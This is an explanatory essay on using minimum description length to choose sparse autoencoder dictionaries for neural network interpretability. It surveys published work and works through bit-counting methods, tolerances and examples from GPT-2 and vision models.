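# Minimum description length as a criterion for choosing sparse dictionaries

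## Sparse dictionaries, how they are usually scored, and what a code length is

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions for rebuilding a neural network's internal states, using only a few directions at a time. Most interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, learn one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes the larger network's internal states as its input. They can train hundreds of SAEs on the same network, with anywhere from a thousand to a million directions, and the resulting dictionaries differ enough that they need a way to choose. They usually check how few directions a dictionary needs at once and how closely it rebuilds the internal states. They could instead use minimum description length (MDL), a principle from statistics, and choose the dictionary that lets them write down the internal states in the fewest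 bits.

### From neurons to latents

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token of text (a word or part of a word) or patch of an image. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model whose activations were lists of 512 numbers, one per neuron. Such a list is hard to read because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. For example, one neuron in that model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that stands for a single concept monosemantic.

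A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or mixture of neurons. This could not work if all the concepts were present at once, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a single sentence or image contains very few of the many concepts a whole dataset may span. A few directions from a long list should therefore account for any one activation.

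Bricken and colleagues tried to train a network with readable neurons and concluded that this doesn't work. They explain why with an example that has one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, which never occur together and each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for just one concept, but about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, even without superposition. So they left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

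An SAE does this in three steps. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent (a latent is one entry of the dictionary, with a direction and a strength on each input). A sparsifying step then sets most of those numbers to zero. In the basic design this is a ReLU, which zeroes the negative ones; in the TopK design it keeps the K largest and zeroes the rest. Finally a linear decoder adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each multiplied by its strength:

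x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and fᵢ is its strength. The width of the dictionary, D, is the number of latents. It usually exceeds the number of neurons, often by a lot. For example, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons.

An invented example with very small numbers shows the arithmetic. Take the activation (2.1, 1.8, 2.3), a dictionary of four latents, and K = 2. To keep things simple there are no offsets, and the encoder just takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's direction. (A trained encoder has weights of its own.)

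| Latent | Direction | Encoder output | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.80 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.18 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2.10 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.92 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.10, 1.752, 2.336). The squared error, the sum of the squared differences from the original, is 0.0036.

To find good weights and directions, researchers train the SAE on a large number of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues). The basic design minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the strengths. A larger λ pushes more strengths to zero, but the penalty also shrinks the strengths that remain above zero, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. Several later designs control sparsity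 differently. TopK fixes the number of active latents on every input, BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays off.

### The usual score and its weakness

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, which is 2 in the example above. Researchers compare it with a measure of reconstruction quality, often the mean squared error or the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. They can also replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as "loss recovered". Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activation replaced by zeros, and 3.2 with the reconstruction in place. Using zeros adds 5.0 to the loss, and using the reconstruction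 instead removes 4.8 of that increase, so the SAE has recovered 96% of the loss.

Sparsity trades off against accuracy. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language model pretraining, reports results for SAEs of width 8,192 on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, at five settings of the sparsity penalty. As the penalty rises, L0 falls from about 160 to about 23, and explained variance falls from 0.75 to 0.53. The points lie along a single curve. The best such curve a method can reach is its frontier, and a new SAE design normally counts as an improvement if its frontier has less error than the old one at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues say this comparison has dominated SAE development, and they regard it as necessary but not sufficient.

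One problem is that the curve doesn't determine which point on it to choose, and the choice can matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 and only 23.4% at K = 50. They treat reconstruction and feature recovery as outcomes to be checked separately.

L0 and reconstruction error also ignore the width of the dictionary, although picking one latent out of billions takes more information than picking one out of a thousand. Suppose we add a fifth latent to the four-latent dictionary, pointing in the direction of (2.1, 1.8, 2.3). On that input, L0 drops from 2 to 1 and the error drops to zero. If we do the same for every activation in the dataset, L0 is exactly 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, but we have learned nothing, because the dictionary is a copy of the data. Karvonen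 and colleagues mention this limiting case as a reason to distrust the usual score. It is central to *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024), which proposed MDL for choosing SAEs. *Interpretability as Compression* points out that a lower L0 at a given error typically requires a wider dictionary, so minimising L0 alone favours ever wider dictionaries.

Real SAEs stop far short of copying the data, but widening them has a milder effect called feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. At width 512, they found one latent for base64 strings. At 4,096, they found three, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that turned out to encode ordinary text. At 16,384, they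 found many more.

Their other well-known case is a latent in a small dictionary that fires on the token "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern", apparently regardless of context. In larger dictionaries this latent splits into what Bricken and colleagues call "a zoo of different P features", each for a different kind of context. Ayonrinde and colleagues say there are dozens of these and consider them a waste of dictionary space, because the extra latents explain little that the single one did not.

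Bricken and colleagues, however, suspect that the model really does have many P features and that the small dictionary lumps them together. Some of their other splits support this. At width 512, one latent covers the word "the" in mathematical prose. At width 16,384, one latent covers "the" in machine learning and makes "dataset" and "classifier" likelier as the next word, while another covers it in abstract algebra and does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". These differences affect what the model predicts, so someone studying the model would presumably want to know about them. The usual score can't distinguish splits like these from splits that only add clutter, because it improves whenever the extra latents lower L0 or the error.

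### Bits, entropy and two-part codes

A score that counts both a dictionary's length and its active latents needs a common unit, and information theory provides the bit. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) considers how much a sender can shorten transmissions by using the statistical structure of messages, giving shorter codewords to more common messages. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* explains that an outcome of probability p should get a codeword of −log₂ p bits. If the probabilities are right, no other code is shorter on average. Naming one latent out of 8,192 equally likely ones therefore takes log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits.

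The average length under this rule is the entropy. For an event that happens with probability p, and otherwise does not, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A latent that is active on one input in ten has p = 0.1. Reporting "on" takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits, and reporting "off" takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits per input. A latent that is on half the time needs one bit per input, and one that is on for one input in a hundred needs about 0.08 on average.

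Although each binary digit must be sent whole, a code can average about half a bit per input by encoding several inputs together. For pairs of inputs, the code could use 0 for off-off, 10 for off-on, 110 for on-off and 111 for on-on. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where each one ends. If the inputs are independent, off-off occurs 81% of the time, and the average is 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per input. Encoding longer blocks brings the average closer to 0.47.

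So far the sender and receiver have agreed on the probabilities in advance. Usually the sender has to find the regularity in the data and transmit that too, which leads to the two-part code. Its total length is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with the help of H. Grünwald illustrates this with polynomials fitted to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe, but it misses most points by a wide margin, and describing those errors takes many bits. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all n points, leaving no errors to describe, but its n coefficients take many bits. The total is smallest for a curve between these extremes that is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

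The MDL principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total. It goes back to *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, where Rissanen (1978) observed that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed to have generated it. Minimising that number determines both the number of parameters in the model and their values. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) credit Rissanen's paper with coining the term and introducing the two-part code for statistical models of this kind.

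Two features of the principle matter when applying it to neural networks. First, it does not assume that any of the candidate models is true. Grünwald describes preferring simple models as a strategy for learning from limited data, which may be a clever strategy even when the world is complicated. Second, the hypothesis it selects can depend on the code. The −log₂ p rule fixes L(D|H) for a probabilistic hypothesis, but no equally natural rule fixes L(H), and a hypothesis that is short under one code may be long under another. Statisticians later developed versions of MDL that remove much of this freedom, but users of the simple two-part form have to choose a code and justify their choice.

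These codes are also lossless, meaning that the receiver gets back exactly the data that was sent. That would be a poor goal for activations, because most of the bits would encode decimal places that make no difference to the network. Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with approximate copies, instead concerns the lowest rate (bits per item) that keeps the distortion (the error in the copy) within a set limit, called the tolerance. In the four-latent example, rounding the strengths 2.10 and 2.92 to 2.1 and 2.9 raises the squared error from 0.0036 to 0.004, and rounding them to 2 and 3 raises it to 0.02. The sender can use the whole numbers, which take fewer bits, if the tolerance is 0.05, but needs to include the first decimal place if the tolerance is 0.01.

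Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as an approximate two-part code of this kind. The decoder, which the sender transmits once, corresponds to the hypothesis, and the latents' strengths, which the sender transmits for every activation, correspond to the data given the hypothesis. The sender never transmits the remaining error, which only has to stay within the tolerance. The tolerance must be the same for every SAE in the comparison, or else an SAE whose latents are always off would score best, because it needs no bits per activation.

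## Why a short description might be an understandable one

People train SAEs in order to understand a network, but a bit count alone has nothing to do with understanding. Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the two by arguing that an SAE's output is a message, that the message is an explanation, and that the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is better.

### From message to explanation

The message is the two-part code described earlier, with the decoder as one part and the latents' strengths as the other. We can think of the receiver as a friend. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the strengths to a program's source code and the decoder to the compiler.

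They define an explanation as a statement that gives anyone who knows it some information about a phenomenon. This definition is loose enough to cover a list of latents and their strengths, because someone with the list can work out roughly what the activation was. In a footnote, they grant that someone still has to interpret each latent before there is an explanation in words.

The last step is Occam's razor, the principle that, all else equal, the explanation that takes fewer bits is preferable. One reason given is that models with short descriptions often generalise better. Another is that a code can only be short if it exploits regularities in the data, and those regularities are presumably what a researcher wants to find.

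Neither reason ensures that a short description is easy to read. A zip file is a short description of a book, but nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in the longer online version of their paper that "compression alone is not enough to guarantee interpretability", so they add a second requirement.

### Why the parts must be readable separately

The requirement is independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents should be at least approximately the sum of their separate explanations. For activations, summing means adding vectors, while in natural language it mostly means stringing words together, as in "the big blue bouncy ball".

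Human working memory is limited, so people need to be able to understand each latent separately. A dictionary of 25,000 latents contains about 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or four. If the meaning of each latent depended on which others were active, nobody could learn all the combinations.

An invented example shows what the requirement rules out. Suppose every activation contains exactly one of 1,024 equally common concepts. A nonlinear decoder needs only ten on-off latents, because these have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns and the decoder can produce a different activation for each. This code takes ten bits, the fewest possible, but each latent is on for 512 unrelated concepts, so a reader learns very little from any one latent. A linear decoder can instead give each concept its own latent, which makes the code readable, but encoding the 1,024 latents separately takes about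 11.4 bits in total. If we only counted bits, we would choose the unreadable ten-latent code because it is 1.4 bits shorter.

Ayonrinde and colleagues identify three kinds of decoder that meet the requirement:

- Linear decoders meet it automatically, because they just add up the directions of the active latents.
- In a tree-shaped decoder, a latent can be active only if its parent is. For example, "bird" can be active only if "animal" is. Each latent still adds its own direction, and a reader can understand each tree without looking at the others.
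- In a grouped decoder, several latents switch on together and the reader treats them as one feature with several dimensions. A position on a map would work like this, since it needs two numbers that mean little apart.

Work on a different kind of model suggests that small groups of interacting features make a model only slightly harder to explain. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies neural additive models, which add up the outputs of separate functions of one or a few input features. Once features interact, finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction becomes computationally intractable in general. But if the interacting features fall into small groups that don't overlap, finding that set is about as easy as with no interactions.

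Some meanings, however, don't seem to be sums of simpler ones. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks". A linear dictionary can give the company its own latent, which hides how the name is built, or it can use latents for "star" and "coffee", which would also fire together on a passage about drinking coffee under the stars. They built an SAE whose decoder also multiplies active latents in pairs and triples, so that a latent's contribution depends on which others are active. Its reconstructions were about as accurate as a standard SAE's, and classifiers using just one of its latents were about 8% better on average at sorting texts by language, topic and so on.

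The pairs also give a reader more to learn. Koromilas and colleagues counted 292,361 pairs with a noticeable interaction, had a language model rate 70,000 of them, and found 8,550 (12%) to be highly interpretable. Strict additivity therefore can't be necessary for understanding. But most of the rated pairs weren't highly interpretable, so additivity still seems like a sensible default.

A linear decoder guarantees only that the latents add up to the activation. The rest of the network processes that activation nonlinearly, so the latents' effects on the model's behaviour may not add. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how close these effects are to additive. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 strongest latents and recorded how the model's output changed. They then gave each latent a fixed effect and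 added these effects to predict the output for new subsets. The predictions ranked the subsets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 (1 would be perfect) over 18 combinations of model and task. Including effects for pairs of latents raised the correlation to 0.996.

Adding separate effects together worked much less well for steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding latents' directions to its activations. With 16 published steering directions, Ma and colleagues got a rank correlation of only 0.587 from separate effects alone and 0.779 with pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues expect additivity to help with interventions too, by letting researchers change one latent without considering the others. Judging by these results, additivity is a good approximation when researchers remove latents that are already active, but a poor one when they add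 several directions at once.

### The cost of learning the dictionary

The friend in the argument only has to run the decoder, but a person has to learn what each latent means, and the bit count doesn't include that effort.

For activations of 768 numbers, the decoder directions of a dictionary with 16,384 latents take about 100 million bits at 8 bits per number. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore these bits because the sender transmits them only once, and over a billion tokens they add just 0.1 bits per token. If a person needed ten minutes to work out what each latent means, learning the whole dictionary would take about 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how researchers automate the interpretation of latents, gives 16,384 to 262,144 latents as the typical range and calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. At ten minutes per latent, the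 largest of these dictionaries would take about 22 years. This effort can't be spread over a billion tokens as the sender's bits are, because no one will read the latents for that many tokens.

A criterion that counted the effort of learning what each latent means would tend to favour narrower dictionaries than the MDL criterion does, because doubling the width adds about one bit per active latent to the message but doubles the number of meanings to learn. There would be exceptions, since two latents with clear meanings may be quicker to learn than one polysemantic latent.

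Some meanings may also be hard to learn at any width. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) argues that people and machines can communicate through named concepts only if each name means much the same to both. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think existing words are often inadequate because machines have concepts that people lack, and that we should coin new words. They say a good new word is general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. The MDL criterion also favors latents that are neither very general nor very specific, but it does so to shorten the code.

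Independent additivity partly addresses the objection about time. If latents make sense separately, a researcher can look up only those active on the input being studied. For 64 active latents, that would take about 11 hours at the same ten minutes each, and much less if a language model had already written the explanations. Ayonrinde and colleagues also point out that explanations that only a machine can follow are useful for some purposes.

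However, looking up latents one at a time can also mislead the reader. *DECODE* describes cases where two latents split a single concept along an arbitrary boundary. Each looks monosemantic by itself, so checking them separately doesn't reveal the split. The reader gets two clear explanations, but neither shows where the boundary lies.

Researchers could measure the cost of learning instead of guessing at it, as I did with the ten minutes above.

 

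*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether people have learned a machine's concept by asking them to predict it on new examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) similarly counts a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp its meaning and so tell which inputs it fires on. The number of examples people need to pass such a test would be a reasonable measure of how hard a latent is to learn.

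### When the most accurate copy looks wrong

Image compression gives another reason to doubt that efficient codes suit people. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) separate the error in a copy from its perceptual quality, which they define as how closely the statistics of the copies match those of real images. They prove that requiring perfect perceptual quality generally means using more bits or accepting more error.

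Their simplest case is a source that produces 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. If the sender transmits nothing, the receiver does best by always guessing 0, which is wrong 10% of the time. But the output is then all zeros, unlike the source. If the receiver instead guesses 1 at random with probability 0.1, the output has the same statistics as the source but is wrong 18% of the time.

The same thing happened when Blau and Michaeli trained 98 small networks to compress handwritten digits. At low bit rates, the networks with the least error produced poor-looking digits. Networks also trained for perceptual quality produced convincing digits, but at two bits per image most were the wrong digit. With squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest error possible at the same bit rate.

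Ayonrinde and colleagues cite this trade-off as an inspiration. The parallel with SAEs is loose, because Blau and Michaeli study how the copies look, whereas interpretability researchers read the code itself. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a code with few bits and little error has the other qualities people want. Blau and Michaeli prove that the conflict arises for nearly all error measures, so changing the measure doesn't remove it. Someone who cares about perceptual quality has to measure it, and the same is probably true of interpretability.

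### Simplicity among other virtues

Philosophers of science have long treated simplicity as one of several qualities that make an explanation good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on this work to judge interpretability methods, and distinguishes three measures of simplicity. Parsimony counts the things an explanation refers to, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. L0 measures parsimony, so replacing it with description length means measuring conciseness instead.

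They say this switch solved three problems for SAEs: undesirable feature splitting, the choice of width, and the existence of several equally good explanations for the same activation. That is a strong claim, given that the original paper tested the idea on toy models and handwritten digits. Elsewhere, though, they call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity only one of the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Another is fruitfulness, or success in predicting data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation. The third is being hard to vary, which means that small changes make the explanation less accurate or more complicated. They worry that SAE explanations are too easy to vary. Some latents help to reconstruct activations but barely affect what the model does, so researchers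 could alter them without making the explanation of its behaviour any worse. Counting bits discourages needlessly wide dictionaries, but they say it remains unclear how to ensure that the latents affect the model's behaviour. This concession is notable because Ayonrinde also led the work that proposed the MDL criterion.

All of these virtues are meant to indicate that an explanation is true. A true and concise explanation can still be hard for a person to follow, so the framework doesn't show that short explanations are understandable.

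### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Some evidence on that gap comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They trained 151 very small networks, built like language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever they attend to. They used this to write computer-assisted proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

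| Proof | Knowledge of the network it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: runs all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also how the parts do the task | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs that used more understanding of the network were far shorter, but they also guaranteed less. Some other proofs of about two million operations guaranteed almost nothing. Length is therefore informative only alongside the strength of the guarantee, just as description length is informative only at a fixed tolerance. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got stronger guarantees when their simplified picture of the network was more accurate.

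Ayonrinde and colleagues see this link between short proofs and understanding as a sign of a deep connection between interpretability and compression. The evidence supports them only in part, because it mostly shows that understanding makes short proofs possible, while the MDL criterion depends on short descriptions producing understanding. Gross and colleagues report a little evidence of that, such as a short proof which revealed that part of the network hardly depends on the last number in the input. But they say that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They also measured understanding by how many free parameters a proof leaves unexplained, and a proof with fewer of these has less to check, so some of the link with length is built in. In larger networks, small errors in the simplified picture can compound from one part to the next, and a proof that allows for the worst case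 may then guarantee nothing.

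## How the bits are counted

Sending activations can take bits to specify which latents are active (identity bits), how strongly each one fires (magnitude bits), the error left over, and the dictionary itself. Published methods differ in which of these they include, and there are at least three ways to count the identity and magnitude bits.

### Which latents are active, and how strongly

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a simple upper bound:

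description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For each active latent, the sender transmits its number in the dictionary, which takes log₂ D bits, and its strength, which takes B bits.

They apply this to a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token. They store each strength as an 8-bit number but drop the sign bit, because strengths are never negative, so B = 7. Since log₂ 25,000 is about 14.61, identifying the active latents takes 65 × 14.61 ≈ 950 bits and recording their strengths takes 65 × 7 = 455 bits, for a total of 1,405 bits per token.

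Listing the latents uses more bits than necessary, because their order carries no information. The decoder adds up the same directions whether the sender lists latents 12, 507 and 9,114 in that order or any other. There are 65! ways to order 65 latents, so specifying one takes log₂ 65! ≈ 302 bits.

The sender can avoid this waste by numbering every possible set of 65 latents and sending the number of the right set. The count of such sets is "D choose L0":

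D! / (L0! × (D − L0)!)

Its logarithm for this SAE is about 647 bits, which brings the total down to 1,102. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), a study of dictionaries that group their latents into blocks, uses this exact count for a vision model. The count assumes that the receiver already knows how many latents are active. If that number varies, the sender has to transmit it too. Ramírez and Sapiro, who worked mainly on images, allow log₂ D bits for this in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), which is about 15 bits here.

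Both of these counts treat all latents alike. Entropy takes account of how often each one fires. After rounding the strengths, we can record how often each latent takes each value, including zero, and add up the entropies:

H = −Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v)

pᵢ(v) is the share of inputs on which latent i's strength rounds to v. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this sum for their comparisons. They encode each latent separately because of independent additivity.

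The entropy of a single latent splits into identity bits and magnitude bits:

Hᵢ = H(pᵢ) + pᵢMᵢ

The first term is the on-off entropy from earlier, where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the latent fires. Mᵢ is the entropy of its rounded strength when it fires. Suppose a latent fires on one input in ten, and when it fires its rounded strength is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and 3 and 4 an eighth of the time each. Then Mᵢ is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four values were equally common. The latent takes 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.75 ≈ 0.64 bits per input.

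If all 25,000 latents in the GPT-2 example fired equally often, each would be active on 0.26% of tokens, and their on-off entropies would add up to 652 bits. That total is slightly more than the exact subset count because it also covers the varying number of active latents.

Real latents fire at very unequal rates. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) is about latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, a threshold about 40 times the average rate in this example. Suppose 100 of the 25,000 latents each fire on a quarter of tokens, supplying 25 of the 65 active latents on average, and the other 24,900 supply the remaining 40 equally. Reporting that a latent is on then takes 2 bits for a common latent and 9.3 for a rare one, compared with 8.6 for every latent when the rates are equal. The total falls to 510 bits. For a given L0, the sum of the on-off entropies is highest when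 all the rates are equal.

| Way of counting | Identity bits | Total with 455 magnitude bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list (the bound) | 950 | 1,405 |
| Exact subset count | 647 | 1,102 |
| Entropy, equal firing rates | 652 | 1,107 |
| Entropy, 100 common latents | 510 | 965 |

Even the entropy sum can exceed the length of the shortest possible code. If two latents always fire together, reporting one of them is enough, but the sum includes the entropy of both.

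Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) leave out the width and use L0 as the rate in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. L0 is convenient for proving theorems, but it can't be used to choose the width because it doesn't include it.

### The leftover error and the dictionary

Ayonrinde and colleagues don't charge for the leftover error. Ramírez and Sapiro do, because their code is lossless.

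Fel and colleagues take a middle course, in which the sender transmits just enough of the error to reach the tolerance. They split the error into uncorrelated directions. If the variance in a direction is λ and the tolerance allows δ per direction, correcting that direction takes

½ log₂(λ/δ) bits

or nothing if λ is below δ. An error variance of four times δ therefore takes one bit, and sixteen times δ takes two. They use the same formula for the strengths of active latents, so a latent whose strength varies a lot gets more magnitude bits than one whose strength is nearly constant. (Their calculations use a smoothed version, which adds 1 to the ratio inside the logarithm.)

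The remaining item is the dictionary. Whether Ayonrinde and colleagues are right to ignore it depends on the amount of data. Ramírez and Sapiro round the dictionary's numbers more finely as the data grows, with a step of 1/√n for n data points. Each number then takes about ½ log₂ n bits, and a dictionary of D directions with m numbers each takes about

(mD/2) × log₂ n bits

Fel and colleagues use nearly the same formula and divide it by the number of activations. The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. For this dictionary, the formula adds 0.29 bits per token over a billion tokens, but about 1,595 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, which is more than the 1,405 bits of the message itself. Leaving the dictionary out of the count is therefore harmless for SAEs trained on billions of tokens, but with a small dataset doing so favours dictionaries that are too wide.

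### The selection procedure

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose an SAE in five steps:

1. Set the tolerance. This can be a limit on the reconstruction error, or on the model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations. With a small dataset, measure the reconstruction error on data that the SAE did not train on.
2. Train a set of SAEs, with different widths and sparsities, that all stay within the tolerance.
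3. Round the strengths more and more coarsely, and stop before the loss exceeds the tolerance.
4. Compute the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths and add these up.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding each active latent to about 5 bits raised the error by about 0.0001. This was roughly as much as the error varied between the SAEs being compared, so the rounding made little difference to accuracy.

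### How the choices can change the winner

The tolerance can decide the outcome by itself. Consider two invented dictionaries, each with 40 active latents. The narrow one has 4,096 latents and an error of 0.099 before rounding. The wide one has 16,384 latents and an error of 0.035. Suppose that rounding the strengths to b bits adds 3.2/4ᵇ to the error of either one. (Each extra bit halves the rounding step, which divides the squared error by four.) The upper bound then gives these totals:

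| Tolerance | Narrow dictionary | Wide dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Too inaccurate | 40 × (14 + 3) = 680 bits |
| 0.10 | 40 × (12 + 6) = 720 bits | 40 × (14 + 3) = 680 bits |
| 0.12 | 40 × (12 + 4) = 640 bits | 40 × (14 + 3) = 680 bits |

At a tolerance of 0.10, the narrow dictionary has almost no room for rounding error, so it needs 6 bits per strength and does not give the shortest total description. Raising the tolerance to 0.12 reduces this to 4 bits per strength, which is enough to make its total description the shortest.

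It is unclear whether the ranking of real SAEs changes with the bit rate in this way. A reader of the paper's online version asked whether one SAE might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they expected this, at least when all latents share one precision, but had not tested it rigorously.

One way to make the tolerance less arbitrary is to base it on how much error a task can stand. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, more and more coarsely and measured how well linear predictors, such as simple classifiers, still performed. Accuracy at recognising and outlining objects barely fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. The right tolerance therefore depends on what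 the activations are used for, and a researcher who wants to explain everything the model can do would need the strictest tolerance that any task requires.

It also matters whether the tolerance applies to the activations or to the model's output. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2. The SAEs in each pair had the same width, about 31 active latents and almost the same reconstruction error, but one was also trained to preserve whatever a linear predictor could read from the activations. With that SAE's reconstructions in place, the model's predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original (the divergence was 1% to 3% lower), but the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name in a set of test sentences.

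A limit on reconstruction error would hardly distinguish the two SAEs in a pair. A tight limit on the change in text predictions could exclude the standard SAE, while a tight limit on errors with names could exclude the other. Deshpande did not measure description length, so we don't know how much this matters for the MDL criterion in practice. But the result shows that two SAEs with equal activation error may not be equally faithful to the model.

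Ayonrinde and colleagues round every latent to the same precision. The reader who asked about bit rates also suggested giving each latent its own precision, since the model might use some latents only as on-off switches. Ayonrinde and colleagues answered that entropy already accounts for this difference, because a latent that is only ever on or off takes at most one bit.

That is right if the latent's strength has just one value when it is on, but it doesn't help if the strength varies and the model ignores the variation. Suppose dictionary A has 16,384 latents, 30 of them active, and the model uses the exact strength of every active one. Dictionary B has 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, but for half of the active ones the model only uses whether they are on. At 7 bits per strength, A takes 30 × (14 + 7) = 630 bits and B takes 40 × (12 + 7) = 760. If we drop the strengths that the model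 ignores, B takes only 20 × (12 + 7) + 20 × 12 = 620 bits, fewer than A.

This saving is available only if the tolerance applies to the model's output. When the tolerance applies to the activations, it makes more sense to use the same rounding step for every latent. If every direction has length one, changing any latent's strength by 0.1 moves the reconstruction by 0.1. Latents with wider ranges still need more bits. With a step of 0.1, a latent whose strength ranges up to 1.6 has about 16 possible values and needs up to 4 bits, while one that ranges up to 12.8 needs up to 7.

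Counting the bits needed to correct the leftover error can also change which dictionary is chosen, because inaccurate dictionaries are no longer excluded. Suppose an SAE has a message of 400 bits but leaves an error of twice δ in each of 768 directions. If correction bits aren't counted, this SAE is excluded for missing the tolerance. Under the formula that Fel and colleagues use, correcting each direction takes half a bit, so the SAE's total is 400 + 384 = 784 bits, and it would be chosen over an SAE that meets the tolerance with a 900-bit message.

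I would rather not count such a result as an improvement in interpretability. Nearly half of the 784 bits describe error that no latent explains, so a reader learns nothing from them. But if we don't count bits for error, an SAE that barely meets the tolerance scores almost as well for accuracy as one that beats it easily. The more accurate SAE's only advantage is that it can round its strengths more coarsely.

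These choices matter most when the totals are close, as they often are. Fel and colleagues found that description length changed little near its minimum, and they had tried only a few block sizes, so they trust the direction of their result more than the exact size it favours. The direction held at four tolerances, from 1% to 20% of the variance. A ranking that holds under several reasonable ways of counting is much better evidence than a single total.

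### Training on entropy directly

The MDL criterion only compares trained SAEs, so a researcher has to train many and keep one. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of compute, and suggest that future work add entropy to the training loss.

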